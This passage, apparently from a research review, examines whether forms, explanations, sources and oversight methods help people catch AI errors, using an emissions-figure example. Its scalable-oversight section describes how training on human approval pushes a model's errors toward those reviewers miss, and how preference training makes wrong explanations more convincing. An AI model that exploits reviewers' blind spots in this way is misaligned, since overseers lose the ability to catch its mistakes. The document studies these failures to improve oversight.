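Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that are more like the fields of a form. Their 214 participants, all in Britain or the United States, each reviewed five pieces of AI writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Each piece came with a plan that listed the steps the AI had followed. The researchers had instructed the AI to make a mistake in three of the five plans, and the mistakes carried over into the writing. One of these plans contained a wrong step, one left out an essential step, and one added irrelevant steps.

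Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready the draft was for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The control group clicked "Proceed".
- The assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in taking it, by picking an answer from a short list or typing their own.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
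- The last group did both exercises.

Everyone then rated the draft again and wrote feedback on it, including any problems they had found. Good feedback could earn a bonus. The researchers used this feedback to judge who had caught the mistakes.

So even the control group wrote comments about what was wrong. The experiment can therefore show what a more specific prompt adds to an open request for comments, but not whether writing improves on a decision made without comments. The assumptions group may not have written more than the control group, since they could answer the prompt by picking from the list.

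The assumptions group accepted the fewest flawed drafts and the what-if group accepted the most, and this was the only significant difference in overreliance. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest good drafts, which is consistent with better error discrimination, but it did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but its main results show only that it did better than the what-if prompt.

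An appendix seems to contradict even this, where the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks.

| Group | People | Rank in the raw data | Accuracy in the model, as printed | Accuracy if the model is upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 59 | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 60 | 3 | 52% | 48% |
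| What-if | 50 | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model's ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking in the raw data. The results by task are also reversed, with people doing worse on drafts with planted mistakes in the raw data but better in the model. The most likely explanation is that someone coded the model's outcome the wrong way round, so that it predicts wrong judgements instead of right ones. In that case, the last column gives the true figures, which don't contradict the raw data.

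But the paper doesn't acknowledge any such error, and the appendix has other problems. It gives two different p-values for the difference between the assumptions group and the control group, 0.002 and 0.33. The usual correction for multiple comparisons wouldn't explain a gap that wide. Until someone reruns the analysis, it is best to treat the benefit of the assumptions prompt over no prompt as unproven.

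Interviews with twelve other people, who thought aloud as they worked, suggest how the assumptions prompt might help. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. After being asked about assumptions, this person went back to a step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source. With both kinds of prompt, participants often returned to source material they had barely looked at. If that is typical, the prompts lead people to check the AI's work, and the case for a form depends on that checking.

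Three of the twelve instead valued the assumptions prompt because it helped them understand the AI's motivation or how it thinks. Understanding why the AI took a step is different from checking whether the step is right, and it could make a bad plan more persuasive by giving the reviewer a reason to defend it.

The what-if prompt has a different weakness. A reviewer who imagines what would happen if a step failed learns how much the step matters, but not whether it is right. The emissions reviewer could explain at length how serious a wrong figure would be for the company without looking at the year.

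Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but doing both brought no clear gain in accuracy. A manager who asks reviewers whether they find a form useful may therefore learn little about whether it works.

### Putting the AI's answer into one's own words

A structured justification requires reviewers to put the case in their own words. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested something similar with 85 students and recent graduates in Europe. Each participant used a chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins on a balance. A researcher then graded an open answer to measure their understanding.

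One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot explained something, asked the user to explain it back, and corrected any misunderstanding. A third group could respond to counterarguments and common misconceptions. A fourth group got hints and had to attempt the problem before seeing a solution.

Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but got a higher average grade, 2.36. On the coin puzzle, users of the ordinary chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4, and those who got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher. That was the only significant difference in grades between the ordinary chatbot and any other version.

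Explaining back raised grades by about 0.7 standard deviations in both tasks, a bigger effect than the one-sentence explanations had in the larger puzzle experiments. But with only about 21 people in each group, neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The versions also differed in ways unrelated to reflection. The ordinary chatbot gave long, complete answers, while the others usually answered in a paragraph or two and offered summaries and quizzes. Some people may have learned more simply because they had less to read.

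The experiment measured learning. The researchers planted no mistakes in the chatbot's answers, so the results can't show whether explaining an answer back helps people notice that it is wrong. Explaining it back could even do harm. One participant described scrolling up to the chatbot's answer to make sure they had understood it, which checks their understanding only against the AI's own text. If that text is wrong, a careful user will learn the mistake thoroughly, and the chatbot will confirm that they have understood. A review form therefore needs to have reviewers check the answer against the source.

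It may also matter whether people explain their reasoning before or after they see the AI's output. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) in which people learning to program had to set out their reasoning step by step before the AI revealed its code. This kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying. It is one of the few examples of people putting their reasons into words before seeing the AI's output, though it too concerned learning.

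### Systems that question the user

An AI system can also ask users questions instead of giving them conclusions. According to Eleftheriou and colleagues, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people became better at spotting flaws in reasoning when AI explanations were phrased as questions. This is encouraging for prompts that make people look for faults, provided that participants still accepted the sound arguments. Eleftheriou and colleagues also cite research in which questions increased engagement but did not further improve learning.

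Reflection machines question a user's reasons for a decision, whereas an ordinary form accepts whatever the reviewer types. If the emissions reviewer entered "table shows 4,310", a reflection machine might ask which year the column covers. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recommend these machines as a way to make people trust decision aids more critically. They argue for the design on philosophical grounds and do not test whether its users catch more errors.

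Their analysis of automation bias does suggest when such questions would help. In what they call weak automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at readily available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows about the evidence but follows the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of American Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, who acted on the system's threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

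The distinction isn't always easy to draw from behaviour alone. They also describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots obeyed, although other instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist. Some of the pilots who obeyed the automated checklist may never have looked at the instruments, and others may have looked but believed the checklist.

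Most of the steps tested so far target weak automation bias. Making reviewers wait, guess first or answer a question about the column heading gives them a chance to look at the evidence, and in the meal experiment looking was enough. Looking wouldn't help a reviewer who reads "2019", assumes that the AI must have had a better source, and accepts the figure. It would be useful to ask her what the AI could know that the table doesn't show.

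## What happens when the AI's explanation is itself wrong?

A reviewer who wonders what the AI could know that the table doesn't show may find an answer on her screen, because systems built on language models usually give reasons along with their answers. She needs reasons for the form, and using the AI's is easier than finding her own. This does little harm if the AI's reasons are sound, but if they are wrong, her form repeats the mistake.

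The danger depends on how the reasons and the answer go together. Suppose the company in the opening case emitted 3,980 tonnes in 2020, and 4,310 is the figure for 2019. The AI could then produce any of these outputs:

| | The AI's output | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasons | 3,980, from the Scope 2 row under 2020 | Little |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 3,980, because it is the lowest figure in the table | She rejects a right figure |
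| Wrong answer, visibly bad reasons | 4,310, because emissions fell from 4,310 in 2019 to 4,310 in 2020 | Little, if she reads the reasons |
| Wrong answer, plausible reasons | 4,310, from the Scope 2 row under 2020 | She accepts a wrong figure |

A reviewer who judges each output by its reasons will be right about the first and third outputs and wrong about the second and fourth. The fourth is the hardest to catch because it looks just like the first on the screen. She can tell which of the two column references is true only by checking the company's report.

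### Two kinds of false explanation

"The 2020 column shows 4,310" is a false claim about the company's report, while "I took the figure from the 2020 column" is a claim about how the AI reached its answer. The second claim can be false even when the figure is right, because a language model can arrive at a number one way and then give a sensible reason that played no part in producing it. A model could also accurately describe how it misread a column.

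*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as supporting details that describe why an answer is correct, whether or not they show how the model reached it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) likewise treats a model's rationales as plausible text, not as a record of its decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for someone deciding a single case, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning, as long as it helps them find out whether the answer is right.

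That seems correct for the emissions reviewer, who can read the column heading however the AI got its number. But her manager would benefit from a faithful account of the AI's method. If the AI finds the right figures by picking the lowest number in each table, it will fail on the first company whose emissions rise, and a faithful account would warn him. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will work elsewhere. A reviewer who writes "the AI used the 2020 column", however, is making a claim that she can't check and doesn't need in order to judge the figure.

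### Agreeing because there is a reason

Lane and colleagues ran their experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that holds competitions for start-ups working on social problems. Its staff reject about half of all proposals at a first screening. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals from a 2024 health competition, deciding whether each one passed or failed on five criteria. Of them, 72 worked for the programme or had other ties to it, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale. The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's, which screeners did not see in the no-AI condition.

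| | No AI | Recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passed the proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI failed the proposal | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of the rise in agreement. The rationale made a clear difference only for subjective criteria, such as whether a proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. When the AI failed a proposal on one of these criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. On factual criteria, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

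Competition proposals have no answer key, so the experiment measured agreement with the AI rather than accuracy, and the screeners may have been right to follow it. But the rationales that swayed them were arguments about quality, which they could not check against the application as they could a claim about a prototype. Screeners who clicked around more after the AI failed a proposal on factual grounds also overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. They may have found mistakes by checking, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for support. No screener had to write reasons; those who failed a proposal only had to name the criterion.

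Kim and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could tell whether people were relying on right or wrong answers. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an imaginary chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources, and each participant saw every combination. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

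People might resist bad arguments better on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 common-sense questions about everyday situations, each with one right and one wrong answer. They had GPT-4o argue for or against each answer, then asked people to rate how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments added no facts about the situation. For example, if someone drops a glass, "the glass bounces" sounds more plausible once somebody mentions a trampoline, even though there isn't one in the question.

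Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 points in the two sets of questions, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. The gap between right and wrong answers therefore shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 in one set and from 1.94 to 1.05 in the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes listeners wonder why it needs an argument.

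The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, which makes the comparison less reliable. But a change of raters wouldn't explain why arguments against the same wrong answers lowered their ratings by about as much as arguments in favour raised them. People rated plausibility and had no decision to justify, so the study didn't directly test justification forms. It shows that a model can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer even when readers need no special knowledge to reject it.

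### Flaws that people notice

A wrong explanation can help people doubt a wrong answer if it visibly contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. Participants relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in the chatbots' text, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

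People may judge an AI's answers less accurately when they see the kinds of explanation they prefer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people judge an AI's answers to questions about a passage of text, with different kinds of explanation. Explanations that automatically highlighted the words behind an answer got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who saw them scored highest. Pafla and colleagues call it a dilemma that the better an explanation supports an answer, the more harm it does when the answer is wrong. However, the groups' scores didn't differ significantly, and the AI was wrong half the time, which gave an advantage to anyone inclined to distrust it.

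*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether showing people more of an AI's reasoning helps them catch its mistakes. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers. GPT-5.1's overall advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and of the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. Every group had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, so the experiment compared the displays but didn't test the effect of the wait. It also didn't test the effect of having participants write down their own reasons.

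| | Advice only | With separate assessments | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 68% | 72% | 72% | 77% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 36% | 40% | 35% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 63% | 64% | 67% |

Decisions improved from the first column to the last mainly because people agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence for transparency than it appears. People's ability to tell wrong advice from right (d′) barely changed, rising from about 0.31 to 0.38. The criterion rose from about 0.31 to 0.56, which means that people needed more evidence of a fault before they rejected the advice. Someone who accepted all the advice unread would have scored 75%.

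Showing people the separate assessments affected their decisions only when the assessments agreed with each other. On those listings, people rejected 25% of the AI's wrong advice, down from 37.5% when they weren't shown the assessments. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was equally accurate whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, which meant that agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in each.

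When a reviewer checking an emissions figure sees 4,310 in both the AI's answer and its explanation, she may feel that she has two pieces of evidence, but the figures agree because the same model wrote both.

### Something outside the explanation

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations. The links increased people's reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones, as we would expect if the links helped people spot errors.

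Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants clicked on one or more of the sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the links helped more by looking credible than by informing anyone, which could explain the extra reliance on right answers. But a credible-looking link should also make a wrong answer more convincing, so the minority who clicked probably account for much of the fall in overreliance. Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the sources were accurate, but an AI system's own citations often aren't.

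Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants looked at eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's prediction of whether it was true and how certain the prediction was, and they could open the two documents behind the prediction with one click on the same screen. One group saw no further explanation, one saw reasons for the prediction, and one saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. Participants chose either to use the prediction or to do more research.

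| | No explanation | Reasons for prediction | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used right predictions | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong predictions | 36% | 39% | 32% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's predictions, right or wrong, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. But people with an explanation were less likely to open all the documents. Reading fewer documents did no detectable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted them. An explanation that misquotes its source would be more dangerous to a reader who doesn't open the source. Some participants reported catching errors by comparing the explanations with the documents.

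These people were much better at telling whether the AI was right than the people judging car prices. One likely reason is that they could check most of the claims against the documents, while the people judging cars had nothing on the screen that could establish what a car was worth. But the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure. For example, choosing to do more research is easier than overruling the AI. After every claim, participants also ticked which kinds of information they had used. They didn't have to write reasons first, but the question may have prompted them to open the documents for later claims.

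### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations do not always encourage overreliance. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided, so people had good reason to skip it.

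A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let p be the chance, as the reviewer sees it, that the output is wrong. Let L be what it costs her to accept a wrong output, and k the cost of a check that would reveal the error. Checking is worth the trouble when

k < p × L.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that one output in twenty is wrong, and that accepting a wrong one would waste twenty minutes of her time later. Her expected loss from accepting an output unchecked, p × L, is then one minute. She should be willing to spend ten seconds reading a column heading, but not five minutes studying a reporting rule. With a better AI system, p is smaller, so less checking seems worthwhile.

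Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, people overrelied on the AI as much with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more effort, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard mazes. None of the studies used written reasons or a forcing step, although Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing steps also work by changing the effort involved.

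These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones because an explanation can affect two parts of the inequality. It lowers k, the effort of checking, by pointing to the exact row and column. But if it sounds convincing, it also lowers p, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, and then even an easy check seems pointless. The first effect was stronger in the harder mazes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the second seems to have been stronger when an explanation stood alone, while links to sources gave people an easier way to check.

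Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people check whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a way through and highlights a path. Finding a path might mean exploring every dead end, but checking the highlighted one takes a few seconds. They compare this to a well-known class of mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. An explanation that highlights the words or facts that most influenced a model doesn't let people check the answer in this way. It may show why the model thought a review was fake and still leave the reader unable to tell whether it was.

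To support the theory, they collected 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

| | Tests | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | All 5 |
| Explanation doesn't allow verification | 24 | 3, and people did it without explanations too |

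The pattern is striking, but it includes only five successes, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The theory is most convincing where anyone can see in advance what a check would involve, as with the maze or a factual answer that quotes a trusted source.

Checking an AI's explanation is better at confirming a right answer than at exposing a wrong one. Suppose an AI says that a maze can be solved and highlights a path. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI is right, but if it crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. A reviewer who finds that the AI's reason is false therefore doesn't yet know whether its answer is wrong. She has ruled out only a right answer with sound reasons, and she still has to find the right answer herself.

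### Measuring whether reasons expose errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to score a model's explanations by how well they help readers judge its answers. They call this quality error verifiability. A rater first judges whether an answer is right from the question and answer alone, and a rater then judges it with the model's explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers missed without the explanation, wrong answers caught without it, right answers doubted without it, and right answers accepted without it. The score is the average accuracy, with the explanation, over the groups:

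v = ¼ (v<sub>wrong, missed</sub> + v<sub>wrong, caught</sub> + v<sub>right, doubted</sub> + v<sub>right, accepted</sub>).

Each group counts equally, however many answers it contains. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its explanations persuade readers to accept every answer. Readers would be right 90% of the time, but the explanations would score ¼ (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing. As with d′, a general readiness to accept answers does not raise the score.

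Three language models supplied most of the ratings. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of 19 students, who judged answers to competition mathematics problems, and found moderate agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanations and 80.9% with them. This difference of four judgements out of 152 is too small to show that explanations hurt, but there is no sign that they helped.

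Zhu and colleagues followed two small models through training and found that making them more accurate didn't make their mistakes easier to see. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic rose by up to 56 percentage points, while the verifiability of its explanations barely changed. Before the model was trained on examples of which responses people prefer, raters using its explanations caught 72% of the wrong answers they had missed without an explanation. After that training, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues think the training made explanations for wrong answers more fluent and removed clues to the mistakes.

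Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give less verifiable explanations. Two of the larger models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, now have successors, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. If the tendency holds, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will come with plausible reasons.

Rewriting the explanations to be simpler, more formal or better organised didn't reliably help, and on school arithmetic it made every score worse. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers a model was least confident in barely helped, because its confidence poorly predicted which answers were wrong.

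Two methods did help, and both added information the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08, from baselines of 0.73 to 0.78. The method didn't work reliably for factual questions, where disagreement alone doesn't show which claim is false. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the ones it found wrong or couldn't verify, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09, from baselines of 0.63 to 0.69.

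The second method comes close to telling raters the answer. A reader who sees a claim marked "incorrect" can reject the output without understanding why, and will be wrong whenever the stronger model is. The gains were also modest and mostly measured on language models in place of people. Still, they agree with the results on sources: adding information from outside the explanation helped, while better wording alone did little.

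### A paraphrase and a check

A structured justification has the same weakness if the reviewer only rewords the AI's reasons. Suppose the AI adds a fluent rationale to its wrong figure: "The emissions table lists purchased electricity separately from the company's own fuel use, and its Scope 2 row gives 4,310 tonnes for 2020. This is consistent with the company's gradual move to renewable power." The statements about the layout of the table and the move to renewable power are true. Only the year is wrong. Two reviewers fill in the form:

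| | Paraphrase | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What the source says | The emissions table lists Scope 2 separately from fuel use, at 4,310 tonnes for 2020 | Scope 2 row: 4,310 under 2019, 3,980 under 2020 |
| What counts against the output | Nothing. It fits the move to renewable power | 4,310 is in the 2019 column |
| What I checked | Emissions table, section on renewable power | Column headings |
| Decision | Accept | Correct to 3,980 |

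The reviewer could have written all of the first form without opening the company's report, even though it reads better than the second and refers to two parts of the report. A supervisor who saw only the forms might well prefer the first. The second form contains a figure and a column heading that aren't in the AI's rationale, so the reviewer must have got them from somewhere else.

A copied form is harder to recognise when the AI is right. If the AI had given 3,980 and named the correct column, a reviewer who looked up the figure would have written the same thing as one who copied the AI's answer. The supervisor could tell them apart only if the form also contained a detail that the AI had left out, such as the previous year's figure.

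The first reviewer may have checked two of the AI's claims against the source and still accepted a wrong figure. Perhaps she opened the report, found 4,310 in the Scope 2 row, and confirmed that the section on renewable power matched the AI's description. Both claims would be true whichever year the figure came from, so checking them could not reveal the error. The AI's rationale led her to those claims and away from the column heading, which was the only thing in the report that would have shown her the figure was from the wrong year.

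Reviewers may look in the right place and still miss a figure that breaks a reporting rule, because the AI's rationale can quote the rule correctly but misapply it.

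## Do these methods work when the AI knows more than the reviewer?

Suppose the company's report gives two Scope 2 figures for 2020. One uses the average emissions of the local power grid, and the other allows for the company's contracts to buy renewable power. The reporting rules require the grid figure. The AI returns the contract-based figure and explains that it better reflects the power the company bought. The reviewer opens the report, copies out the row label, column heading and number, and finds that they all match. She has filled in the form honestly, but she still accepts the wrong figure, and she has recorded more evidence for it than if she had just clicked to accept it.

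A form can prompt a reviewer to use what she knows and to look for something she would recognise, but it can't explain what the rules mean. The workers in Beck's study missed most of the errors that broke a rule, even with the rules on their screens. When a reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge an output, more deliberation may only give her a stronger argument for accepting it.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that checking a piece of work usually takes about as much competence as doing it, and sometimes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The exception is work with an easy check, such as the bat-and-ball problem, where adding up the two prices tests the answer. There is no such check for deciding whether a growth process is exponential or whether a step in a proof is valid, and people are most tempted to rely on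 AI for this kind of work.

Reviewers may not notice when they have reached the limit of what they can judge. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) objects that remedies for overreliance assume people can tell when they don't know enough and will respond to a prompt to reflect. In Frederick's study, participants who wrongly answered 10 cents found the question easier than those who got it right.

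### When reviewers' judgements train the model

Scalable oversight researchers look for ways for people to judge AI systems more capable than they are. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the basic idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. For example, a second AI might help the reviewer, or two AIs might argue opposite sides while the reviewer decides which is right.

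A reviewer's mistake can affect later answers too, because developers use people's judgements to train models. If she approves a wrong figure and her approval is used in training, the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers in future.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimising a model for human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model gets the year wrong as often as it breaks a reporting rule, and its reviewers catch 77% of the wrong years but only 31% of the broken rules, as Beck's workers did. Training would then penalise wrong years about two and a half times as often as broken rules. The model should improve faster on years, so a larger share of its remaining errors would be broken rules, which reviewers usually miss.

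Bowkis and colleagues argue, without running an experiment, that AI agents doing safety research are likely to make mistakes unlike human ones and eventually to use arguments that people can't follow. A reviewer could still write reasons for accepting such an argument, but those reasons couldn't be based on understanding it.

### Reading both sides

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple ways of helping people judge an AI on subjects they didn't know. In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

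Participants first estimated the probability that each answer was right. They then questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, without using outside sources, and gave a final estimate. Before the conversation, half of them read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, so they received the opposing case that a "consider the opposite" prompt asks people to find for themselves. Everyone explained their conclusions afterwards, so the experiment did not test the effect of writing reasons.

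Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments showed no overall benefit in the planned tests.

When the model's original answer was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right significantly more often, with no detectable loss in accuracy when the model was right. That would mean the arguments helped people tell the model's errors from its correct answers, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. In a test they had planned, reading both arguments did not reliably increase how much further people moved towards right answers than towards wrong ones. The arguments mainly made people move less towards the model's answer.

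Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. That is an achievement for people who didn't know the subject, but it depends on the AI contradicting itself. They would find much less if a model's account of contract law were false but consistent.

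Scores on a newer version of Frederick's reflection test did not predict how well people did. Being willing to question one's first answer may not help much without the knowledge to find a better one.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the second experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its answers were right 75% of the time.

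Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but this structured guidance did not help. For one Lojban problem that depended on whether a sentence meant "cry" or "scream", GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each word.

| Correct answers | Conversation with a chatbot | Online research |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% | 75% |
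| People with the AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI and extra help | 73% (both arguments) | 73% (research questions) |
| People without the AI | 55% (first guess) | 73% (online research) |

The last figure comes from a separate group of only ten people, whom the researchers did not assign at random. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that people are better off without AI, but the range of scores suggests that some people are much better researchers than others.

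Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something. But giving some participants research questions to guide them did not reduce the rise for wrong answers, and it made the rise for right answers smaller.

In the first wave of the study, participants could earn a $100 bonus by writing short summaries of their reasoning. In the second, everyone had to write summaries, and each correct answer earned $15. The guided group did slightly worse than the control group in the first wave and about the same in the second. Because the writing requirement was not randomly assigned, and pay and instructions also changed between waves, comparing the waves can't show whether writing helped.

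The summaries do show how people reasoned. In the published version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), one participant who grew more confident in a wrong answer reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another followed the suggested research questions, expecting any error to show up as a mismatch, and found none. A third admitted they were not close to an answer and leaned towards the AI's because the AI was usually right. All three explanations would look like honest entries on a review form.

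Poor guidance was part of the trouble. Experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of these questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the share was 55%.

### What it means to find nothing wrong

A search that turns up no contradiction should raise a reviewer's confidence, but by how much depends on whether she would have recognised one. Let r be the chance that the AI is right before she checks, and s the chance that her search would expose a wrong answer. If her search never makes a right answer look wrong, then the chance that the AI is right after she finds nothing is

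r / [r + (1 − r)(1 − s)].

With r at 75%, an expert whose search would expose nine in ten wrong answers can raise her confidence to about 97% if she finds nothing, while a novice whose search would expose one in ten should raise hers only to about 77%. Both would write "I found nothing against it", and the novice may not know how few wrong answers her search would expose. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people made a related mistake by growing more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims.

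### Why not simply accept the AI's answer?

In both experiments, people who accepted every answer without research would have scored at least as well as the participants did. Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight should include this baseline, and that a method must beat it to be useful. They knew of no published test with human judges in which a scalable oversight method had worked better than letting people consult a leading model that gives arguments for its own preferred answer.

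In a seemingly more encouraging study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. Participants reported strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer had fewer turns on average than those that ended in a wrong one (4.5 against 5.6). A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

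This strategy can work without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, 75% of which are right. Together they get 80 right, while the model alone might get only 75. But once the model also gets those 20 right, the person adds nothing.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have asked more about the hardest questions. It also doesn't explain why people with the model did better on a second task, answering questions about long stories that they had no time to read in full. On that task, the number of turns had no clear relation to accuracy. Still, the reanalysis is a reason to doubt that cross-examination produced the gains on factual questions.

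These experiments used old models. Participants in the first talked with GPT-3.5, although the paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the opposing arguments. The second used GPT-4. A newer model might write better research questions, which would make guidance more useful. It would also get more answers right, so reviewers would have to do better just to match it. The experiments are good evidence that people can research a wrong answer and come to trust it more, but they can't show how large the effect is with today's models.

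### Experiments with newer models

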